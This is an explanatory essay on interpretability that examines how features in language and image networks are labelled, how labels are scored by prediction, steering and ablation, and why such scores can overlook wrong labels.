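# Can an internally consistent description of a neural network feature still be wrong?

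## What a description of a neural feature claims, and what can test it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network reaches its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. In much of this work, researchers notice that an internal quantity rises on certain inputs and describe, often in three or four words, what they think it represents. Others then rely on that description to monitor a model for a topic, edit its behaviour, or argue that it has learned some fact. But a description can be internally consistent and fit all the evidence its author looked at, yet still be wrong, because an incompatible description can fit the same evidence equally well. This problem is called underdetermination.

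### Activations, features and labels

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A language model does this for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the layer's activations. Each position in the list belongs to one unit, or neuron. The list can be treated as a vector *h* in a space with one axis per unit, so a mixture of units is a direction in that space.

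A feature is a unit or direction that researchers treat as standing for something. Single units are the obvious place to look, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest model of it,

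*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

where *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present on the current input. If the features outnumber the dimensions, their directions cannot all lie at right angles, so a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. This does limited harm as long as few features are present at once.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean the thing inside the model and sometimes the property of the input it encodes, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. If "feature" means only the vehicle, a description of the feature is a claim about its content, and a label is a short description.

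Most of the features that people describe come from two tools, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property off the activations. The researcher picks a property, such as "this sentence is in French", gathers examples with and without it, and trains the probe to find the direction that separates them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. The researcher doesn't choose a property in advance, so the result is thousands or even millions of unnamed directions.

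To name a feature, researchers usually run the network over a large body of text, record how strongly the feature activates on each passage, and sort the passages by activation. A person, or more often now another language model, then reads the twenty or so strongest passages and writes a phrase that fits them all.

### Three ways to be consistent

A label from this procedure nearly always fits the examples it came from, because its author chose the words to cover them. This is the most common kind of internal consistency and the easiest to achieve. The passages that activate the feature most strongly are also a small and atypical sample of everything it responds to.

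Logical coherence is a stricter requirement. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether the model takes a statement to be true. It should give opposite answers for a statement and its negation, and researchers have used this requirement to search for a "truth" direction without labeling which statements are true. The requirement rules out some directions, but properties other than truth also flip when a statement is negated.

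The newest kind of test is a round trip, as in natural language autoencoders. One component turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. A close match means that the text carried information about the activation, but it doesn't establish that the text is true, because two components trained together can learn wording that allows accurate reconstruction even if its ordinary meaning is false.

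In all three cases, the description agrees with something that helped produce it. An external check is a test that could have refuted the description and whose result was not used to write or select it.

Two descriptions are rivals, and need a test to decide between them, only when both fit the available evidence but lead to different predictions in other cases. Williams and colleagues argue that a network may have several good decompositions at different levels, much as a biologist can study an organ or its cells, and that the choice between them depends on the researcher's purpose.

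### Predictive, causal and behavioural checks

Suppose a feature's 20 strongest examples are all sentences from news reports that name a capital city. "Capital cities" and "places in the news" both fit all 20, so rereading them can't show which description is better. A predictive check tests whether a description correctly predicts when the feature will be active on new inputs. To distinguish these two descriptions, the new inputs must include texts that fit one but not the other. The researcher therefore collects 50 texts of each of four kinds and counts how often the feature fires, meaning that its activation passes some threshold.

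| Kind of text | Number of texts | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city, in a news report | 50 | 48 |
| Capital city, not in the news | 50 | 6 |
| Other place, in a news report | 50 | 45 |
| Neither a capital city nor news | 50 | 2 |

Precision and recall measure how well a description matches when a feature fires. Precision is the share of matching inputs on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. The description "capital cities" matches 100 texts, and the feature fires on 54 of them, so precision is 54%. The feature fires 101 times in all, so recall is 54 out of 101, or 53%. "Places in the news" also matches 100 texts, but the feature fires on 93 of them, so precision is 93% and recall is 92%.

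Testing a label requires both precision and recall. A third label, "capital cities in the news", also fits the original examples perfectly and has the highest precision of the three, at 96%. But its recall is only 48%, because it misses the 45 firings on other places.

The measured precision of a label also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose that in ordinary text nine out of ten mentions of a capital came from news reports. On a sample with that mix, "capital cities" would have a precision of 88% (0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 12%) and would seem fairly accurate. The researcher revealed the label's weakness by deliberately including capitals in recipes and novels. The winning label has also been compared only with the alternatives somebody thought of. "Proper names in news reports" might do equally well on these 200 texts.

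A predictive check tests only what activates the feature. Testing what the feature does next requires a causal check, which changes the feature inside the network and looks for the effect that the description implies. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations, replacing *h* with *h* + α*w* for some strength α. If "capital cities" is right, steering while the network writes a recipe should make it mention cities like Paris or Nairobi. If "places in the news" is right, it should mention towns of any size and perhaps use a reporter's phrasing. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, here by subtracting *f*·*w*. The researcher then checks whether the network can no longer name the capital of Kenya, as "capital cities" would imply, or write the opening line of a news story, as "places in the news" would imply.

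Causal results need careful interpretation because a large α can push the activations into a region that no real text reaches, where the model's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally operates. It's also possible that one property activates a feature while a different property describes its effect on the output. The predictive and causal checks would then support different labels, and both results would be correct.

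A behavioural check tests what the description implies about the whole model's behaviour in a new situation, without examining or changing the model's internals. If the model tracks "places in the news" and uses this in its writing, it should treat an invented village in a news report much as it treats Paris there, and treat the same village differently in a fairy tale. But a model could behave this way without using the feature at all. Williams and colleagues grant that many algorithms can usually perform a given task, so success at it does not reveal which one the model uses. They still argue that interpretability researchers undervalue behaviour as evidence, because edge cases and patterns of failure can rule out particular mechanisms.

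### Errors, or a broader meaning?

The winning label does not explain eight of the feature's activations. Six were on capitals outside the news, and two were on texts that involved neither capitals nor news. Either the feature represents places in the news and these eight activations were errors, or it represents something broader that covers them all.

Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor. In the classic example, a detector in someone's head fires for horses and occasionally for a cow on a dark night. It may represent "horse" and be wrong about the cow, or it may represent "horse or cow at night" and never have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces the problem to the simplest causal theory of meaning, on which a representation represents whatever causes it. Under that theory,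 if crumpled paper blowing down the street makes you think you see a cat, your "cat" representation covers the paper too, so this apparent error, like any other, counts as a correct use.

This problem applies to feature labels. A predictive check scores a description by how well it matches the feature's activations, so "horse or cow at night" will score higher than "horse" if the test set contains enough cows at night. The higher-scoring label is the right one for predicting activations, but it could be the wrong one for saying what the feature represents, and counting more activations won't decide between those two aims.

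### What the frog's eye detects

The standard case in this literature is a frog experiment, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), which reports recordings from single fibres of the optic nerve. Earlier physiologists had stimulated the retina with small spots of light and sorted the fibres into those that respond when light comes on, when it goes off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that laws found this way could be true and still mislead, because a spot of light is a narrow sample of what a frog sees. They used a wider range of stimuli, including things a frog would eat and things it would flee. They placed the frog in front of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects around the hemisphere's inner surface.

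The group of fibres that impressed them most did not respond when the general lighting changed. A large dark square moving through the field of view produced no response when its straight edge was in front, but a good one when a corner was in front. The largest response to movement came from a dark object about half as wide as the fibre's receptive field, the patch of the view that affects it. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, the fibres did not respond. Placing a fly-sized object on the photograph and moving only the object produced an excellent response, which disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

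They named these fibres "net convexity detectors", though they admitted that they had been tempted to call them "bug perceivers". They generally named each fibre after the quality that excites it most. People now label features in artificial networks in a similar way, from the examples that activate them most strongly, but few of these labels have been tested with controls as good as the photograph.

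The controls are strong predictive checks. They rule out "any moving pattern" and also "any small dark spot", since the spot must move against its background. But they do not establish that the signal means "bug". The same paper reports that a frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and that any small moving object can fool it. In a pond, "bug" and "small dark thing moving against its background" predict almost the same firings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a possible alternative in which the signal means that there is a black spot at a certain place, evolution favoured eyes that locate black spots, and the frog gets fed because flies happen to look like them. On that reading, a frog that snaps at a dangled pellet has made no perceptual error.

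Some accounts of misrepresentation appeal to function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, and misrepresentation may be a similar failure to perform a function. Fred Dretske proposed that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a signal R indicates a condition C if, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is one. R acquires the function of indicating C when evolution or learning recruits it because it indicated C. If R later occurs without C, it is in error.

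Dretske found an example that is awkward for his own account. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north and so guide them down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This can be described as a mistake about where the safe mud is, or equally well as no mistake, because the magnets had the function of indicating the local magnetic field and did so correctly. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacterium finds the mud by way of the field. Dretske responded by reserving definite content for creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing. Barry Loewer objected that the list of ways is still closed, because learning stops at death. The restriction also seems to imply that innate perception can never be wrong.

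PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* lists this indeterminacy of functions as the main objection to the teleological approach. The bacteria also raise the distality problem of how far out along the causal chain the content lies, at the field or at the mud. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober say that purely probabilistic causal theories must solve both problems together, which they call "the hard problem" for those theories.

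Ruth Millikan instead bases a signal's meaning on **how later stages use it**. In the frog, the later stage is the system that aims and shoots the tongue. Shooting the tongue helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where it struck, so on her account the signal means "frog food". The account allows for many false alarms, because the signal only had to match the presence of food often enough to be useful. It also seems to explain why the signal represents the fly rather than the light reflected off it, though critics reply that the frog would not have eaten without that light either.

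Other critics complain that the contents come out too specific. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, or from going after a healthy one with a crow standing next to it, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski illustrated the problem with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing red things and climb a hill each morning to look at them, which keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means "no predators here", and the kimu do not represent red at all, even though they would walk into a pack of predators to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. Karen Neander prefers to tie content to causes. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* sets out a version in which a state represents F if its function is to be caused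 by F. This fits better with vision research, according to which the brain represents visible surfaces before invisible properties such as being nutritious.

None of these theories is generally accepted, but they suggest where to look in an artificial network, where training takes the place of natural selection and the later layers are the consumers. Researchers can seldom reconstruct what training rewarded in one direction among thousands, but they can test what the later layers do with it. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, hold that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive behaviour that suits its content. For the invented feature, one could check what the model writes after the six stray firings on capitals. If it continues as though it were in the middle of a news report, that supports reading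 the firings as errors. If it continues as normal, the firings may be too weak to matter, or the label may be too narrow. Later layers can also use one signal in several ways, which makes its content indeterminate, as in the frog's case.

### Grading the claim

Much confusion about features comes from using evidence for a modest claim to support an ambitious one. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels.

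| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations statistically encode the feature: some decoder does better with them than a given predictor does without them. |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance. |
| L3, identification | The analysis recovers the feature directions themselves, apart from their order, sign and scale. |
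| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature, by ablation or steering, moves behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural counterfactuals that played no part in fitting it. |

The levels are not a ladder on which each rung implies the ones below. They record how much evidence a claim owes.

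Even L2 depends on choices that a score alone doesn't show, such as the type of decoder. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each present with probability *p* and independent of the other, that share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². For each feature, it explains a share of variance *R*² = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. The best linear decoder has an *R*² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. Someone using only a linear probe might conclude that the network barely encodes either feature.

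The result also depends on the tolerance. Inferring "place in the news" from the invented feature's firing gives the wrong answer on 15 of the 200 texts, an *R*² of 0.70. That is more than enough for L1. It passes L2 at a tolerance of 0.3 but fails at 0.1.

The gaps between the higher levels are wider. We can sometimes read features' values without having settled which directions generated them, which is L2 without L3. Shi and colleagues also cite a result by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This is a reason to doubt that a good score proves discovery. A reconstruction can also preserve everything the model does downstream without reproducing the computation the model performs, which is L4 without L6.

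Steering and ablation belong at L5, which requires a change in behaviour "through the claimed pathway". If adding the invented direction fills a recipe with place names, the behaviour has changed, but it has changed through the claimed pathway only if the later layers respond to the direction as they do when a real news report activates it. L6 also requires the description to predict the results of experiments that nobody has yet run. For instance, it might predict that ablating the feature will worsen the model's continuation of a news story about a village but not its continuation of a travel guide to Paris, whereas the description "capital cities" predicts that the travel guide will get worse.

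## Neurons in BERT and GPT-2 labelled from their strongest examples

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a clear label in one dataset and an unrelated label in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this in BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into vectors instead of continuing it.

The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about what a song meant. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, those that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described people taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would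 have found a consistent label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a second Wikipedia sample and ran all 624,712 sentences through BERT. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a special token placed before the first word. Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. Some sets were the strongest examples of a randomly chosen neuron, some were the strongest examples of a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and the rest were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether it contained strongest examples or random sentences.

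Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Random directions yielded patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets, so being easy to label is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the network.

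Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could identify which corpus most sentences came from using their BERT vectors, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region of BERT's vector space in each corpus.

The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten strongest sentences may therefore resemble one another because they are neighbours, even if nothing they share increases steadily along the direction. In the sets where annotators saw a pattern, the distances between the strongest sentences looked more like distances between neighbours than in the sets where they saw none. The third cause is that some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

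Every corpus has ten strongest sentences for every neuron, even if it contains nothing the neuron responds to. The novels may have had no songs in them, which would explain the change of pattern if their activations were much weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations for pairs of corpora and found that 38% overlapped. In those cases, unrelated sentences activated the neuron about equally, so a lack of suitable sentences doesn't explain the change. In the other 62%, sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly, and their pattern might still be the better label.

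Some of BERT's directions track the same thing in all four corpora, but many more track something only within one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one corpus and almost none in all four. "Questions about songs" may therefore be a fair description of neuron 221 on Quora, but it is a mistake to treat it as a description of the neuron in general.

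### GPT-4 as labeller and examiner

Two years later, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) automated the labelling and scored every label. It used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, formatted as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short label for the neuron.

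Next came the simulation. GPT-4 received the label and some new excerpts, without the neuron's activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

where *ā* and *s̄* are the averages and the sums run over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and a score near 0 means that the label was no help. Because the excerpts played no part in writing the label, this is a genuine predictive check.

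The difficulty of the check depends on which excerpts are used. If a neuron fires on 1% of excerpts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't fire on any of ten random ones, which leaves no activations to predict. The team therefore used "top-and-random" scoring, with five excerpts chosen because they activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.

They also devised a causal version of the score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in notes for a university course. It replaces the neuron's real activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions of the next token move:

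ablation score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

Here *D*(simulated) is the average change in the predictions after that replacement, and *D*(average) is the change when the neuron is held at its average activation instead. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged. Computing this for every neuron took too much computation, so the team relied mostly on correlation, which they had found was a reasonable proxy.

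OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on neurons drawn at random from all 48 layers, with a weaker model as the simulator, and got an average score of 0.12. Their simpler prompts raised scores when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

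Lee and colleagues also rated by eye some of GPT-4's labels for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. Five of them looked at a display of each neuron's activations and gave the labels an average of 4.4 out of 5. In their own simulations, neurons chosen by the same rule had an average score of only 0.23. The weaker simulator may explain some of that gap, but we would also expect a gap if labels can look right beside a neuron's activations and still predict new ones poorly.

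Bills and colleagues got higher scores by looking for directions instead of single neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between writing a label for each one and adjusting the direction to fit the simulated activations better. Atkinson and Feucht give the resulting average as 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. But Bills and colleagues selected these directions for their scores, so 0.718 is weaker evidence than the same score would be for an unselected neuron.

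OpenAI acknowledged the method's limits. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and labels were less successful in larger models. A neuron might represent several unrelated things, or one thing for which people have no word. Even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, as happened with neuron 221. The labels also don't describe how a neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

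### Testing the best labels on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels of 300 neurons chosen at random from the top scorers. About 1,700 neurons, or about one in 180, had scores of at least 0.8 and so qualified. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and on nothing else.

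To test the first half of the claim, the researchers needed inputs that fit the label, so they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases for each label and write a sentence using each one. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

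On average, a neuron fired on about two thirds of the inputs that fitted its label (a precision of 0.64), and the label covered half of the neuron's firings (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information, but they were often wrong in ordinary cases. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evening but not on the "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

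OpenAI could fairly reply that it had claimed less than this. A score above 0.8 meant that a label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. A label that is right about only the strong activations will have low recall by that standard. The zero threshold doesn't explain the low precision, though, because even the faintest response to "Thursday" would have counted in the label's favour.

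Across the 300 labels, F1 and OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1. OpenAI's scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the score didn't help distinguish the better labels in this group from the worse ones.

Huang and colleagues use an imagined neuron to explain how a poor label can score so well. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them perfectly. The error can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the label can have a perfect score even though its precision is only one half.

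Other labels are too vague to test cleanly. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to describe neurons in a programming language, since its expressions have fixed meanings. Such a description would be harder to read, but there would be less room to reinterpret it after a failed prediction.

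### Scores that overlook a wrong label

Most neurons fire rarely, and the "2001" example is one case of this general problem. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 texts, or 1%. The table compares four possible labels for it. Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the label and the neuron agree. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firings that the label covers and the share of non-firings that it leaves out.

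| Label | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never applies to any text | 99.0% | 50.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Too narrow: matches 50 of the firings | 99.5% | 75.0% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Too broad: matches all 100 firings and 100 other texts | 99.0% | 99.5% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Exactly right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A label that never applies is 99% accurate, because the neuron is inactive on 99% of the texts. Balanced accuracy lowers that label's score to 50%, but it still gives 99.5% to the label that applies to twice as many texts as it should. For a neuron that fires on one text in 10,000, the balanced accuracy of a label that is too broad by the same factor would be 99.995%.

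Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used the same idea to test the metrics themselves. Their "missing labels" test takes a correct list of the texts that contain a concept and removes half at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. Their "extra labels" test doubles the list with random texts, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should score both altered lists lower than the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 metrics on units from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every version of both tests.

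Only five metrics clearly passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1
- intersection over union, which divides the number of texts where label and neuron agree that something is present by the number where at least one of them does
- the area under the precision-recall curve

Accuracy failed both tests. Precision failed to penalise labels that were too narrow, and recall never penalised labels that were too broad. Recall's failure has wide consequences because researchers commonly check a label by showing people a neuron's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall.

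Correlation passed when the texts were a random sample but failed with top-and-random sampling, in which half the sample came from the strongest examples. Doubling the list then lowered the score for only 60% of the real neurons and 44% of the simulated ones. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why labels with high scores from OpenAI had such modest F1 scores in Huang's test. They also compared metrics on neurons whose function is already known, such as the output units of an image classifier, by how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and top-and-random correlation 0.66, about the same as recall. Their 2025 results therefore confirmed Huang's doubts about the scores, but they attributed much of the problem to the sampling and found ordinary correlation to be the best metric.

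Even a metric that passes gives the same score to labels that match the same texts. For example, "song meanings" and "nested quotation marks" would score the same on a sample of Quora questions where the two always occur together.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes labelling by language models as a rapidly growing line of work, and the choice of examples has changed too. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI studied labels for sparse autoencoder features and found that those written only from the strongest examples were too narrow. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation worked better for weaker activations. This is compatible with the worry that labels are too broad, because the two faults arise at different stages, and the labels that Huang and colleagues tested had both. A labeller who sees only the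 strongest examples misses other things that activate the feature, which lowers recall. A scorer who relies on those examples rarely sees texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and so overlooks low precision.

### Swapping a neuron's value

A label could predict a neuron's activations well and still describe something the model never uses. Huang and colleagues tested for this with an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They first run GPT-2 on "The year after 2000 is" and record the value of a neuron that supposedly represents years. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's value with the recorded one. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year in this task, it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

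They built tasks of this kind for labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons. One task asked for the capital of a country, and another asked for the past tense of a verb. Because information in these layers is spread over many neurons, they swapped neurons in groups. They ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's label for the concept had scored, swapped the top few percent, and compared the effect with that of swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

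On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random. For example, the labels would not have helped someone find which neurons to edit to change GPT-2's information about capitals. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

Swapping all the neurons together did change the model's answers, so there were effects for the labels to identify. Huang and colleagues also ranked neurons by how selectively they activated on the relevant words in the test inputs, and this worked far better than using the labels. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. The comparison somewhat favours the ranking, which used the test's own inputs, while GPT-4 had never seen them. But it shows that the layer contained neurons with the right effects and that the labels failed to identify them. Even so, Huang and colleagues found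 no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as its label implied, so labelling neurons one at a time may be part of the problem.

### Strongest examples made to order

With image networks, researchers can generate a picture that strongly activates a unit instead of searching a corpus for one. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. The result is called a feature visualisation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a picture can have nothing to do with what the unit does on real photographs.

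Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The circuit contains a classifier that tells photographs from visualisations, which is easy because the two look different. On photographs, the classifier lets through the signal of a unit that responds to feathers, and on visualisations it lets through the signal of a unit that responds to doughnuts. The combined unit therefore recognises feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation with no change in accuracy. They did this by adding units that stay inactive on photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that visualisation produces.

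These networks were deliberately altered, so they prove only that a visualisation can mislead, not that visualisations usually do. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined unaltered networks. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that visualisations and photographs activate largely different units.

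## Sparse autoencoder features tested with new text and by steering

Feature 31936 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has two published labels. On Neuronpedia, a website that stores sparse autoencoder features with their strongest examples, GPT-5 labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels it as film titles containing the word "Hates". Both labels can fit the same examples, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

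To compare the labels, He and colleagues had another language model write new text to fit each one and ran it through Llama. A sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report has several verbs ending in "-s", but the feature's activation was 0. A sentence listing invented films such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* produced an activation of 12.44, while the highest in Neuronpedia's records was 2.97.

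The first result shows that the verb label is far too broad. The second is weaker support for the film label than it looks, because the sentence contained film titles, the word "Hates" and a remark about how absurd the titles were. The feature might respond to "Hates" in any context. To find out, someone would have to test the word in a diary entry or a recipe, and test a list of films whose titles don't contain it.

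### What each test can catch

The generation test turns this comparison into a score. A language model reads the label and writes ten sentences that ought to activate the feature. If *m*ᵢ is the highest activation on any token of sentence *i*, and *M* is the highest activation on record, then

generative accuracy = (number of sentences with *m*ᵢ > *M*/2) / 10

This is close to the precision half of the test that Huang and colleagues applied to OpenAI's neuron labels, with a stricter threshold for what counts as firing. It catches labels that are too broad but not labels that are too narrow. Suppose the Llama feature fires on "Hates" wherever it occurs, and one in 200 sentences with a third-person singular verb contains that word. The chance that at least one of ten such sentences contains it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, so the verb label will nearly always score 0. But "Hates" and "Hates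 in film titles" will both score 1, even though the narrower label misses every firing outside a film title.

Most labels score poorly on this test. He and colleagues scored 300 features in each of six layers, two layers from each of three models. In layer 15 of Llama, 34% of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's default labels passed the threshold, compared with 54% for labels by GPT-5 and 58% for their own. In layer 22 of Google's Gemma 2 27B, their own labels scored highest, at only 27%.

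In a detection test, a judge, usually another language model, reads the label and a mixture of existing passages, then picks out those on which the feature should activate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses 20 new passages per neuron, ten that activate it and ten that don't, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In a model designed to keep most of its neurons inactive, 100 random neurons averaged 0.87, compared with an average of 0.61 in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

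The ten active passages in that test are more likely to be ones that activate the feature strongly, which makes the task easier. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported that its labels got significantly lower simulation scores on random fragments of text than on a mixture that included the strongest examples, though sparse autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives tested.

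Fuzzing is a finer version of detection in which the judge sees passages with particular words marked and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. The description "film reviews" might do well at detection if most passages containing "Hates" were film reviews. It should do worse at fuzzing, because it gives the judge no reason to think that "Hates" activates the feature and "director" doesn't.

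To test a label by steering, the researcher amplifies the feature while the model writes, and a judge decides whether the resulting text fits the label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares this text with text written while the feature is ablated. It also uses purity, which scores judgements like those in detection with a different formula, average precision. It explains which of these metrics are lenient towards broad labels and which towards narrow ones. The table also shows what each test can do about a label that names the wrong concept.

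| Test | Label too broad | Label too narrow | Wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Catches it | Usually misses it | Catches it, unless the new sentences contain the real trigger by accident |
| Detection and purity | Misses it if only slightly too broad | Catches it | Catches it, unless both concepts occur in the same passages |
| Fuzzing | Misses it if only slightly too broad | Catches it | Also catches a label that fits the passage but not the word |
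| Steering | May miss it, because a vague label fits many texts | May miss it | Catches a wrong effect but says nothing about a wrong trigger |

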